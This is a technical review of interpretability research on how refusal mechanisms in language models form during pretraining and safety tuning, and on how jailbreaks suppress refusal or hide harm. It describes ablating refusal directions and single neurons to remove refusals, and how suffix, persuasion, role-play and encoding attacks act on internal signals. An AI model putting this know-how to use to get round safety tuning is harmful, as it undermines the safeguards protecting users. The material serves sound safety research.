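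There is good evidence that the instruct model's refusal direction is mostly not the base model's harmful-versus-harmless direction at that token. Showing that the whole mechanism is new would require a causal test, such as ablating the base model's direction in the instruct model. If refusal depended only on the instruct model's direction, the formula from the previous section predicts that this ablation would remove just 2.4% of the signal (0.155 squared). A large drop in refusals would mean that the two models share something the cosine doesn't measure.

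### What OLMo's refusals depend on

Even a newly built gate needs an input, which could come from pretraining. Reblitz-Richardson investigated this possibility with pairs of requests that are worded alike but differ morally, such as a request for help embezzling from an employer and one for help managing the employer's money honestly. The experiment used interchange patching, which copies internal activity from the model's run on one request into its run on the other, and measured how far the copy shifted the projection on the refusal direction.

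Let E be the shift when the copy includes all of that activity, and E(k) the shift when it includes only the k directions along which moral and neutral text differ most. The ratio

R(k) = E(k) / E

is the share of the full effect that moral content of that breadth can reproduce. Reblitz-Richardson computed it for refusal and also for moral judgement, using a direction that separates approving from disapproving verdicts.

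| Directions copied (k) | R for moral judgement | R for refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

As more moral content was copied, the effect on moral judgement kept growing, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about a quarter. Copying the harmfulness direction alone had an effect of 0.33 on refusal, at least as large as that of all 16 moral directions together. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusals depend on a signal of harm rather than on most of what the model represents about right and wrong.

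If so, an attack could stop OLMo from refusing by hiding one fairly narrow signal, without affecting the model's other moral distinctions. But the harmfulness direction reproduces only a third of the effect, and the study doesn't identify the source of the rest. It also takes 67 attention heads to account for 80% of what heads specifically contribute to the refusal signal, and none of the top ten carries a clear signal of either harm or moral content.

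The sample is also small, with only 42 pairs for refusal. Reblitz-Richardson compared the share of the full effect that moral content accounted for in judgement and in refusal. The shares differed by 0.21, but the 95% confidence interval, from −0.07 to 0.39, includes zero, and resolving the difference would take about 140 pairs. The levelling-off for refusal did appear in both batches of pairs, which is somewhat reassuring.

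### Differences between model families

Reblitz-Richardson ran versions of the test on two other models and got different results. In the table below, the patching results for OLMo and Llama come from layer 12, an earlier layer than in the previous table. The refusal rates in the last column come from separate ablation tests, at layer 19 in OLMo, 13 in Llama and 14 in Qwen.

| Model | R for refusal | R for moral judgement | Harmfulness direction alone | Refusal rate before and after ablation |
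| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.43 | 0.53 | – | 57.5% → 0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 90% → 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.54 | about 0.66 | 0.38 | 100% → 0% |

Llama's refusals depended on about as broad a range of moral content as its moral judgements did. Ablating the refusal direction also cut Llama's accuracy on moral judgement from 75% to 60%, while ablating random directions of the same size left it at about 75%. So Llama's refusals seem to rely on some of the same mechanisms as its judgements of right and wrong. Qwen's refusals depended on more than the harmfulness direction, but 19 pairs were too few to say how much more.

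OLMo's result depends on the layer. The gap between judgement and refusal was 0.42 at layer 16 but only 0.10 at layer 12. Refusal in Llama still responded to about twice as much of the moral content as refusal in OLMo.

The evidence for GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons in text before it answers, is only correlational. During the reasoning, its refusal direction had a cosine of 0.49 with the harmfulness direction and 0.13 with the rest of the moral content. No single direction controlled refusal, and the most effective one that left the output coherent removed only 4% of refusals. The model's decisions could also change after the reasoning began. When Reblitz-Richardson supplied reasoning that excused the request, 6 of 10 refusals became answers (5 of 10 on a rerun). Reasoning that condemned the request made the model refuse 7 of 7 harmless requests.

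These differences limit how far the OLMo history generalises. A gate that responds to one narrow signal could plausibly be added late in training. A late origin is less plausible for Llama, where refusal is entangled with moral content that, if Llama resembles OLMo, dates from pretraining. Reblitz-Richardson traced the relevant directions through training only in OLMo, so the origin of Llama's mechanism is still a guess.

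### How supervised fine-tuning could create the direction

In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Andrey Labunets studied a smaller and older model, OLMo 2 1B, and proposed a way for SFT to produce a single refusal direction. The argument starts from how a training step changes activations. Let W be the matrix that converts the last layer's activation into a score for each token, with one vector in W for each token. Let p be the model's predicted probabilities and r the first token of the refusal in a training example. The gradient of the loss with respect to the activation is

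g = Wp − w

where w is the vector for token r. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the activation towards w. If most refusals in the training data begin with the same word, then w is the same for most harmful prompts, and training pushes all of them in roughly the same direction. On this account the refusal direction is partly a by-product of stock openings such as "I'm sorry".

Labunets checked this by calculating how one training step would change the model's activations. Steps that taught refusals moved activations along the refusal direction, and steps that taught compliant answers or random English moved them the opposite way. At layer 7, the main axis of these changes had a cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction, averaged over seven sets of prompts. That is much higher than the cosine of 0.155 between OLMo 3's refusal direction and its precursor, though the models and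 methods differ.

However, the calculation used the finished instruct model, which already had the refusal direction. Any training step that makes a refusal more likely would probably act through the existing mechanism, whatever its origin. The result shows that refusal training would strengthen this direction, but not that refusal training created it. Repeating the calculation on the base checkpoint would be a better test, because the predicted changes could be compared with a direction that appears only later.

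### After supervised fine-tuning

Labunets also tested ablating the refusal direction at five released checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, using 60 harmful requests. The base model rarely refused, and ablation had almost no effect on it. Before ablation, the SFT checkpoint and the three after it refused nearly every request. Ablation removed some refusals at the SFT checkpoint and substantially more after DPO and reinforcement learning.

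Refusal became easier to remove over the later training stages, but the refusal direction hardly changed. The SFT checkpoint's direction was closely aligned with the final model's across layers and similar in length. Labunets cautions that the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one stage because the checkpoints differ in data, training objective and history.

One possible explanation is that DPO narrowed the margin by which the model is more likely to refuse than to answer. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) offers some support from other models. It compared SFT and DPO versions of four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the DPO version had a lower average score on a set of safety tests in all four. The score fell from 0.874 to 0.830 for OLMo 3 7B and from 0.911 to 0.775 for Tulu 3 70B, a tuned version of Llama. The DPO versions also answered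 more of the harmless requests in one test, with OLMo 3 7B rising from about 90% to 98%. DPO seems to have made these models more likely to answer in general.

The preference data explains at least part of this. Bhalla and colleagues found pairs in which the preferred response answered an unsafe request and the rejected one refused. When they removed the 5% of pairs that most strongly favoured compliance over refusal, OLMo 3 7B scored 0.902 after DPO, higher than it had after SFT.

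They then tested whether the refusal mechanism had changed. They computed a refusal vector from each SFT checkpoint, used it to steer later versions of that model at a range of strengths, and measured how often each version refused. They repeated this with a vector computed from each later version. Success with the newer vector alone would have meant that the direction had rotated, while failure with both would have meant that the model no longer relied on a single direction researchers could use to steer it.

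In most cases the two vectors had similar effects, so later training had preserved the SFT vector's effect. The exception was a training method that steered the model away from refusal during DPO to make it learn to refuse more strongly. After this training, both vectors were less effective at pushing the model towards compliance. Later training can therefore alter the mechanism, but ordinary DPO mostly leaves it in place and changes how readily the model refuses.

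This steering test is more informative than a cosine because it measures the effect of a vector in each model. Running it on OLMo's base and SFT checkpoints would address the question that the cosine of 0.155 does not answer.

These results suggest that OLMo acquires, during SFT, most of the refusal direction that a jailbreak would have to suppress. But pretraining can also affect how well refusal survives later training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* compares a branch that saw safety-related text at the end of pretraining with one that saw ordinary web text. Both branches started from SFT checkpoints with matched refusal rates and went through DPO on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Over three training runs, the web-text branch lost an average of 9.1 percentage points of refusal and the safety-text branch lost 6.8, a small difference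 that comes from the pretraining text.

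## What safety tuning reuses and what it adds: neurons, features and weights

Safety tuning could create a new refusal mechanism entirely from neurons, attention heads and features that the model already has from pretraining. It could leave most of these as they were and change only what activates each one and what later layers do with its output.

The cosine between two refusal directions can't detect this kind of reuse. Suppose a model has two neurons that each add a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. One adds (1, 0) and the other adds (0, 1). In the base model, harmful requests activate only the first neuron, so the difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts points along (1, 0). If tuning makes harmful requests activate the second neuron instead, the difference points along (0, 1). The two directions have a cosine of zero, although neither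 neuron's output vector has changed. OLMo 3's refusal gate looks new but could likewise consist mostly of neurons learned in pretraining, and researchers have to examine its parts to find out.

### Neurons that respond to harm before tuning

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads and a block of neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (*A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, 2026) identified one neuron that helps control refusal in each of several finished Qwen3 models. They then looked at the same neurons in the four available base models, which have 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

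These neurons take strongly negative values on harmful requests, so Kazemi and colleagues recorded the neuron's lowest activation at any token for each prompt. They compared the harmful requests in JailbreakBench with 100 ordinary instructions. In all four base models, the lowest activation largely separated the two groups.

Tuning changed where the neurons activate. In the tuned models, they activate at the tokens that end the user's request and open the assistant's reply. In the three smaller base models, they activate at the harmful words, and in the 14-billion-parameter base model, they activate at the first tokens of the reply. Kazemi and colleagues conclude that tuning changes when these neurons activate and connects them to refusal, but does not create them.

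The evidence for the timing is stronger than the evidence for the connection. The base-model test only recorded activations, so the neurons may have had no influence on refusal before tuning. A comparison with other neurons would also help, because models of this size have hundreds of thousands of neurons, and many probably respond to words about weapons or drugs.

The results for the 14-billion-parameter model are harder to interpret. When Kazemi and colleagues showed the neuron's activity at individual tokens, they supplied a stock refusal as the base model's reply, so the neuron may have been responding to the refusal. Their comparison of harmful and harmless prompts is more reliable because they added only the word "I" to every prompt. Qwen3 may also have learned from instruction data during pretraining, as Qwen2 did.

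### Removing neurons from base models

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, did run a causal test on base models. They looked for a refusal circuit, a small set of MLP neurons that can produce refusals without the rest, in Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B-v0.1. They kept the weights fixed and learned an on-off switch for every neuron by minimising

L = α L(refuse; circuit) + β L(comply; rest) + λ (size of circuit)

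The L(refuse; circuit) term is the prediction loss on refusals when only the circuit's neurons are on. L(comply; rest) is the loss on harmful answers when only the other neurons are on. The remaining term keeps the circuit small, and α, β and λ set the balance among the terms. In all three models, the circuit contained less than 1% of the MLP neurons. The switches did not affect attention heads.

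Yu and colleagues then tested the models on requests from datasets they had not used in the search. The refusal rates below come from BeaverTails, and the rates of harmful answers come from HarmBench. Both are public sets of harmful requests.

| Base model | Refusals, intact | Refusals, circuit only | Refusals, circuit removed | Harmful answers, intact | Harmful answers, circuit removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
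| Llama-3-8B | 48% | 100% | 0% | 48% | 91% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 35% | 100% | 0% | 33% | 89% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 16% | 100% | 0% | 42% | 88% |

Removing the same share of neurons at random increased harmful answers much less. Yu and colleagues conclude that base models already contain weak refusal circuits.

Part of the effect is built into the search, which rewarded harmful answers from the model with neurons removed. It would therefore favour any neurons whose removal makes a model comply, whether or not they normally cause its refusals. The 100% column is even weaker evidence, because it covers only harmful requests and a circuit that refused everything would get the same score. I find the removal results more convincing, because the effect carried over to new requests and the refusals that disappeared were ones the base models had produced without any intervention. These results agree with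 the Qwen and Gemma ablations in *Base LLMs refuse too*.

The circuit is not unique, though. When Yu and colleagues repeated the search on a single checkpoint, the average Jaccard similarity between two circuits (the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either) was 0.26. Two circuits of equal size with that similarity share about 41% of their neurons, whereas two random sets this small would share less than 1%. So the search repeatedly selects some neurons, while many others can substitute for one another.

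### Rebuilding the refusal direction from base-model features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so it may not correspond to anything a person would recognise as a concept. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find better units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

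Here each d is a direction in the dictionary, each z is the strength of that feature on the current token, and b is a constant. Most of the z values must be zero, which pushes each direction to specialise in something, such as Python code or mathematical expressions.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained such dictionaries on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Each dictionary had 65,536 features, with 100 active at a time. The dictionaries described the chat models only slightly worse than the base models, but should have described them badly if tuning had created many new features. Switching from web text to chat text increased the unexplained share of the variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%.

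To rule out the explanation that tuning hardly changes the activations, Galichin and colleagues looked at tokens for which the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13–17% of tokens depending on the layer. Even there, the dictionary matched the chat model's activation more closely than the base model's activation did. Only 10–50% of the features active in either model were active in both. They call this feature drift, meaning that tuning keeps the existing features but changes when they activate.

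They then applied the idea to refusal in Gemma-2-2B. They computed the chat model's refusal direction as a difference of means and tried to rebuild it from the base model's dictionary. They selected features by how much more active each was on harmful than on harmless requests, measured in either the chat model or the base model. In both cases, they combined the selected features to fit the refusal direction as closely as possible.

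| Number of features | Cosine with refusal direction, features chosen in chat model | Cosine with refusal direction, features chosen in base model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

Only 5 of the 64 features appeared in both selections. In the chat model, ablating the direction built from the 64 chat-selected features lowered the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 1.0 to about 0.1, as low as ablating the original refusal direction did. Ablating the base-selected direction lowered it only to about 0.7. Adding the chat-selected direction made the model refuse about half of harmless requests, while adding the base-selected direction caused almost no refusals.

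The base dictionary contains enough features to build a direction that controls refusal, but most of the features needed are not the ones that harmful requests activate most in the base model. We would expect this if tuning reconnects parts the base model already had.

Some of the gap between the two selections follows from the arithmetic, however. The autoencoder rebuilds activations by adding up directions, so the difference of means between its reconstructions of harmful and harmless prompts must be

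Σ (average zᵢ on harmful − average zᵢ on harmless) dᵢ

The features with the largest differences in the chat model are therefore the largest terms in that model's refusal direction, as far as the dictionary captures it. They would fit that direction better than features chosen in another model even if tuning had created the mechanism entirely. The choice of token may widen the gap in fit, because Galichin and colleagues read the chat model at the last token of its chat template but the base model at a line break after the instruction, where it may not be about to generate an assistant's reply.

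The success of the base dictionary is also weaker evidence than it seems. The residual stream in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, and a dictionary of 65,536 directions can describe almost any vector there if it uses enough of them. The limit of 64 directions makes the result more meaningful, because a fit to 64 random directions would reach a cosine of only about 0.17, well below 0.51.

Ablating a vector with a cosine of 0.51 to the whole direction worked as well as ablating the whole direction, though by the formula used earlier for transferred directions it should have left 74% of the refusal signal in place. Much of a difference-of-means direction may reflect things that have little to do with refusal, such as the topics that distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. A low cosine between a base direction and a tuned one, like the 0.155 in OLMo, could then understate how much they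 share of the part that affects refusal.

### Features that appear only in the chat model

Crosscoders seem to give the opposite result on the same pair of models. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. For each token it computes one set of feature strengths, but it learns two directions for every feature, one to rebuild the base model's activation and one to rebuild the chat model's. If a feature is useful only for the chat model, its base direction should shrink to zero. Researchers call these features latents, and they call a latent chat-only if its base direction has a length close to zero.

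Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained a standard crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and found 3,176 latents that appeared to be chat-only. Most were not specific to the chat model, so the count overstates how many concepts tuning added.

The problem comes from the penalty that keeps the latents sparse. For each latent, the standard penalty is

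f × (length of base direction + length of chat direction)

where f is the latent's strength. If a concept matters in both models but less in the base model, the penalty can push its base direction to zero although the base model still represents the concept. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

The penalty can also split a shared concept in two, an effect called latent decoupling. Suppose a concept needs a direction of length 1 in each model. One shared latent incurs a penalty of f × (1 + 1) = 2f. One chat-only latent and one base-only latent together incur f × (1 + 0) + f × (0 + 1), which is also 2f. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared version, so a concept present in both models can appear new in the chat model.

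To measure these errors, Minder and colleagues took each latent labelled chat-only and calculated how well its chat direction could explain the base model's activations. A truly chat-specific latent should explain almost none of them. They also trained a second crosscoder that replaces the penalty with a fixed number of active latents, so splitting a concept uses up two of them instead of one. This crosscoder labelled fewer latents chat-only at first, but most of them passed the test.

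The latents that survived also affected behaviour. Minder and colleagues added latents to the base model's activations, fed the result into the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's normal ones. They tested the 3,176 latents that the improved crosscoder ranked as most specific to the chat model. Over the early tokens of a reply, adding the more specific half of these latents closed 50% of the gap, while adding the less specific half closed 6%.

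Several of the chat-only latents concern refusal. One activates on requests for harmful instructions. Another activates when a user says they dislike French people but not when a user asks about building a bomb. Tuning evidently produced several refusal signals with different triggers, even if a single direction can control whether the model refuses. About 40% of the chat-only latents activate mainly on the template tokens that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. Kazemi and colleagues saw neuron activity move to the same region.

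These findings are consistent with feature drift. A crosscoder uses the same latent strength f for both models on a given token. Suppose a direction exists in the base model but activates there only on legal disclaimers, and tuning makes it activate on harmful requests as well. On those requests, the direction is inactive in the base model, so the crosscoder gives the latent no base direction and the latent looks new. Galichin and colleagues would count the same direction as an old feature that had drifted. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish new latents from old ones that activate in new contexts.

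The crosscoder also misses much of what tuning changed, so a list of its chat-only latents is incomplete. Over full replies, the part of the chat model's activations that it failed to reconstruct was slightly more useful for recovering the chat model's behaviour than the part it did reconstruct.

### The change in the weights

Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by controlling both stages of training, as Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) did in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* with small transformers and an artificial language. Each input combined tasks with a text to perform them on, as a stand-in for requests such as designing a bomb. Whether an input counted as unsafe depended on the combination, just as designing a bomb is unsafe but designing a bicycle or describing a bomb's history is not.

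They trained the models on the language, then to follow its instructions, and finally to answer unsafe inputs with a special null token. They used three methods of safety tuning: supervised examples, DPO, and unlearning, which also trains the model away from the unsafe answer. Let W be a weight matrix before safety tuning and ΔW the change that safety tuning makes. For an activation a, the tuned layer computes

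(W + ΔW)a = Wa + ΔWa

so the old computation continues and the update adds something to it. Jain and colleagues examined both ends of this addition. On the input side, ΔWa was much larger for unsafe inputs than for safe ones, where it was close to zero. On the output side, ΔW wrote mostly in directions that W could not produce. An update from ordinary instruction tuning did this much less.

The matrix studied determines which MLP neurons become active, so safety tuning kept the existing neurons but gave unsafe inputs a pattern of activity that the old weights couldn't produce. This is among the clearest examples of new connections in these experiments.

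Jain and colleagues also scaled the update, replacing W with W + αΔW. Raising α from 0 to 1 increased the separation between safe and unsafe inputs. With supervised tuning, raising α above 1 made the model more resistant to jailbreaks without hurting its performance on safe inputs. They describe their work as consistent with earlier studies, including one by Lee and colleagues from 2024, which found that such tuning changes a model's parameters very little.

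Successful jailbreaks produced activations close to those of safe inputs, and ΔW barely responded to them. For one attack, Jain and colleagues left some task tokens out of the safety tuning, although each did exactly the same thing as a token they had included. The model could perform the task because of its earlier training, but it failed to refuse because ΔW didn't respond to the unfamiliar token. This is the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues hypothesised, in an experiment designed so that the role of each training stage was known.

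Real models may differ. Unlike real pretraining text, the artificial language contained no refusals before safety tuning, so the model had no refusal mechanism to reuse and had to learn one. The unsafe inputs also all had the same one-token answer, which probably encourages a simple update.

Jain and colleagues ran some of the same measurements on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B and found similar clustering of safe and unsafe requests. But for these models they subtracted the pretrained model from the finished chat model, so the difference includes everything Meta did after pretraining.

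### Attention heads in Llama and Vicuna

Attention heads may be another case of reuse. In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that the same heads contribute most to refusal in Llama 2 and in Vicuna 1.5, an instruction-tuned version of Llama. In the 7-billion-parameter versions of both models, head 14 in layer 21 contributed most to refusing and head 4 in layer 26 contributed most to complying. The positions of the main heads also matched in the 13-billion-parameter versions. The researchers concluded that instruction tuning has little effect on the core of the refusal circuit.

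The Llama checkpoint was Llama-2-chat, which Meta had already tuned to refuse, so this comparison does not show a model before and after safety tuning. The meaning of the match depends on which model Vicuna was built from, and He and colleagues say only that it derives from the Llama series. If its developers started from the Llama 2 base model, two separate rounds of tuning gave the same heads this role, which would suggest that pretraining had made those heads suitable for it. If they started from Llama-2-chat, the match shows only that the heads kept their role through further tuning.

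He and colleagues scored each attention head by how much its output raised the score of a refusing word (such as "Sorry" in Llama) relative to a complying one (such as "Sure"). This measures only a head's direct contribution to the next word, so it misses heads that affect refusal by passing information to later layers. They didn't use ablation to find the heads, so a high score doesn't show that refusal depends on the head.

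They found that Llama's refusal head promotes pieces of words such as "sorry" on harmful requests, and "Hi", "Hello" and "welcome" on harmless ones. It seems to me that this head helps choose how to open a reply, with an apology as one of the options. If the same head already does something similar in the base model, tuning would only have to supply the signal that selects the apology. A simple test would be to examine the head in the Llama 2 base model.

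### Old parts and old wiring

Safety tuning adds no neurons or attention heads, so every refusal mechanism trivially reuses existing parts. Reuse is informative when a part had a related role before tuning, as the Qwen3 neurons seem to have had. The claim that tuning reuses the connections between parts is stronger, because it requires that the path from recognising harm to refusing already worked in the base model and that the aligned model still depends on it.

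Yu and colleagues provide some evidence on how much the refusal circuit found in a model before safety tuning matters. They tuned models by changing only the neurons in that circuit, and compared this with changing an equal number of random neurons. The models were base versions of Llama and Qwen and an instruction-tuned Mistral. The table shows the share of HarmBench requests that drew a harmful answer after tuning, averaged over four training runs.

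| Model | Before tuning | After tuning the circuit | After tuning random neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 34% | 11% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 40% | 5% | 13% |

Tuning the old circuit worked better than tuning random neurons in all three models. But tuning random neurons still removed much of the harmful output, and in a separate test that trained Qwen with DPO, both methods eliminated it. Safety tuning can evidently build refusal from parts with no special connection to it. Developers usually tune all the weights, which does not restrict the changes to the old circuit.

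Yu and colleagues also followed the circuit through ordinary supervised safety tuning of Llama, starting each search from the circuit found at the previous checkpoint. After several checkpoints, its Jaccard similarity with the base model's circuit had fallen to about 0.60, so roughly three-quarters of the neurons were shared. But starting from the previous circuit makes overlap more likely. Circuits from independent searches on one unchanged checkpoint reached a similarity of only 0.26, so we can't tell from the 0.60 how much of the base model's circuit the tuned model needed.

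A more direct experiment would repeat the forward ablation test with circuits. It would remove the base model's refusal circuit from the fully tuned model and check whether the model still refuses.

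## Whether jailbreaks hide the harm or block the refusal

A jailbreak might hide the harm, so that an aligned model internally represents the request as harmless and doesn't refuse. Or it might block the refusal, so that the model represents the request as harmful but answers anyway.

These two explanations point to different stages of training. Base models already separate harmful from harmless requests to some extent, so an attack that hides the harm would mostly exploit the limits of that pretrained ability. An attack that blocks the refusal would exploit the gate, which OLMo acquires mostly during SFT, although the Qwen 1.5 base model seems to have a version of it already. Neither conclusion necessarily follows, because safety tuning could also have changed the harm signal or failed to extend it to disguised requests.

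### Two signals at two tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the residual stream at the last token of the instruction with that at the last token of the whole prompt, which belongs to the chat template. They chose these positions because models refused far fewer harmful instructions when they left out the template tokens that follow the instruction.

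At each position they computed two averages, μ₁ for harmful instructions that the model refused and μ₀ for harmless ones that it answered. An activation h then gets the score

s = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₀)

which is positive if h lies closer to the refused harmful instructions. These two groups can't show whether the score tracks harm or refusal, since harm and refusal go together in both. The model's mistakes can, so Zhao and colleagues looked at where harmful instructions that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused would fall.

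| Position | Harmful but answered | Harmless but refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last token of the instruction | Closer to harmful | Closer to harmless |
| Last token of the prompt | Closer to answered | Closer to refused |

For plain instructions with no jailbreak, the score at the end of the instruction tracked whether the instruction was harmful, and the score at the end of the prompt tracked the model's behaviour. Of the nearby tokens Zhao and colleagues checked, only the last token of the instruction tracked harmfulness in all their models, which came from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families.

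The difference of means gives a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues report that the cosine similarity between the two directions is only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

Zhao and colleagues point out that the clustering could also arise if the model answered some harmful instructions because it misclassified them as harmless. The score at the end of the prompt could then still be tracking harm, though inaccurately. They needed an intervention to rule this out.

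### The reply-inversion test

Adding either direction to the activations makes these models refuse harmless instructions, so counting refusals can't separate the two. Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which recognising harm and producing words of refusal would lead to opposite answers. They described what the user wants, asked whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that registers harm should now answer with a word of agreement. The slides by Zhao and colleagues illustrate the test with a request about baking a cake and one about making a bomb:

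| Request | Intervention | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless | None | No |
| Harmless | Add harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Harmless | Add refusal direction | No |
| Harmful | None | Certainly |
| Harmful | Subtract harmfulness direction | No |
| Harmful | Add refusal direction | No |

The harmfulness direction changes the answer the way a change in perceived harm should. It can't just be a direction for agreeing, because it causes refusals in the ordinary setting. The refusal direction pushes the answer towards "No" whether or not the request is harmful, as if it directly raised the probability of negative words.

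In the last row, the model may have been refusing rather than answering the question, since "No" is a natural way to start a refusal. If "No" was a judgement, adding the refusal direction made the model call a bomb request harmless, which would be surprising if that direction represented harm. In the comments on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, one of the authors told a reader that the refusal rate plotted for this test was the share of "No" answers. The author described the refusal direction as fairly shallow, in that it elicits refusal words whose meaning depends on context. The author expected that, without the instruction to choose between two words, steering would make some replies decline to answer and others say something like "No".

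The test is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects judgements of harm, but weaker evidence about what the refusal direction represents, because the model had to use a word that can express either a judgement of harm or a refusal.

### What attacks do to each signal

Zhao and colleagues scored three kinds of jailbreak at both positions: adversarial suffixes, which are optimised strings placed after the request; persuasion prompts, which give the model reasons to help; and templates, which wrap the request in fixed text. Overall, the jailbreaks lowered the refusal score to below zero. The harmfulness score stayed high for some kinds but not all, so Zhao and colleagues claim only that certain attacks suppress refusal without reversing the model's judgement that the request is harmful.

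In Qwen2, a classifier that used only the harmfulness signal caught 75% of the persuasion prompts that had jailbroken the model. For most of those prompts, then, the model had represented the harm internally and answered anyway, but for about a quarter the harm seems to have been hidden, at least from this classifier. The effect of the suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied in Qwen 1.8B Chat is also consistent with a blocked refusal, but they measured only one direction, so the suffix may also have lowered the harm signal.

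Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024) reached a different view in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, after testing 25 types of jailbreak on four chat models. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks lowered the harm signal measured at the end of the instruction, with the smallest effect in MPT 7B. This looks like evidence that jailbreaks hide the harm.

In Ball and colleagues' data, the types of jailbreak that lowered the harm signal most were not the most successful. If jailbreaks worked only by hiding the harm, larger drops should generally have produced more harmful answers. Ball and colleagues describe this part of their evidence as correlational.

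Ball and colleagues also extracted a vector from one class of jailbreaks, representing what the attack does to the model's activations, and used it to make other classes of jailbreak less effective. This suggests that different attacks have something in common inside the model. It doesn't show that they all work by hiding the harm, because a vector that restored refusal directly would have the same effect on the answers.

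A 2023 experiment by Zou and colleagues suggests that jailbreaks block the refusal rather than hide the harm. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) cites the experiment as finding that the model accurately represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks.

### Why the results differ

The two studies disagree partly because they asked different questions, and both findings can be true of the same attack. Ball and colleagues asked whether the harm signal fell, while Zhao and colleagues asked whether the activation ended up closer to those of harmful or harmless requests. Suppose harmful requests average 10 along the harmfulness direction and harmless ones average 2. A jailbreak that lowers a harmful request from 10 to 7 weakens the signal, but the request still counts as harmful because it is above the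 midpoint of 6.

A weakened signal could still contribute to the jailbreak. If the refusal gate triggers only on a strong harm signal, a fall from 10 to 7 might be enough to keep it from triggering. Saying that the model still represents the request as harmful would then be accurate but slightly misleading, because the attack would have worked by weakening that representation below the level required for refusal.

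The effect also depends on the type of attack. Of the three attacks in *HARC*, the persona attack suppressed only refusal, the one that rewrote the request lowered only the harm signal, and the one that hid the request in code lowered both. This is roughly what one would expect, since a persona attack usually leaves the request in plain view, whereas rewriting and encoding change the words from which a model could recognise harm. An average over 25 types will therefore depend on which types are in the sample. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2025) also found that jailbreaks work through different mechanisms and that their structure isn't linear, so a single direction may miss some of what an attack does.

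Models may not represent harmfulness as a single direction either. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harmfulness directions can differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. An attack that only changed which kind of harm a request resembled could therefore lower the request's score on a harmfulness direction averaged over all categories.

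The least obvious source of disagreement is the token position where the harm signal is measured. When an attacker adds a suffix, the last token of the user's message is part of the attack rather than the request. A weaker harm signal at that token could mean that the model no longer represents the request as harmful, or that the signal is still clear at the request's own tokens but hasn't carried over to the end of the message.

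In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) separated these possibilities for role-play attacks. They averaged activations over the tokens of the request itself, and separately over the tokens that open the model's reply. They also wrote a harmless counterpart for each harmful request and put both into the same role-play text. A long role-play text shifts a model's activations in many ways unrelated to harm, and comparing two requests within the same text largely cancels those shifts.

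Let r be the difference between the average harmful and harmless activations without the role-play text, and δ the same difference with it. They measured

ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r)

so a value of 1 means that the contrast between harmful and harmless is as strong along its original direction as before. In the later layers of three models, when role-play had stopped the model from refusing, ρ was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the reply. The harm was still visible where the user stated it, and mostly absent where the model was about to answer.

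However, ρ at the start of the reply was also low, at 0.26 to 0.30, when the model refused despite the role-play text. Most of the fall from 1 therefore happens whether or not the attack works, and only the remaining difference is associated with success. The attack prompts for Llama and Qwen also lacked a system message that the plain requests had, which could account for some of the fall. Gemma 2 9B had no system message in either case and showed the same pattern, with a ρ of 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the start of the reply.

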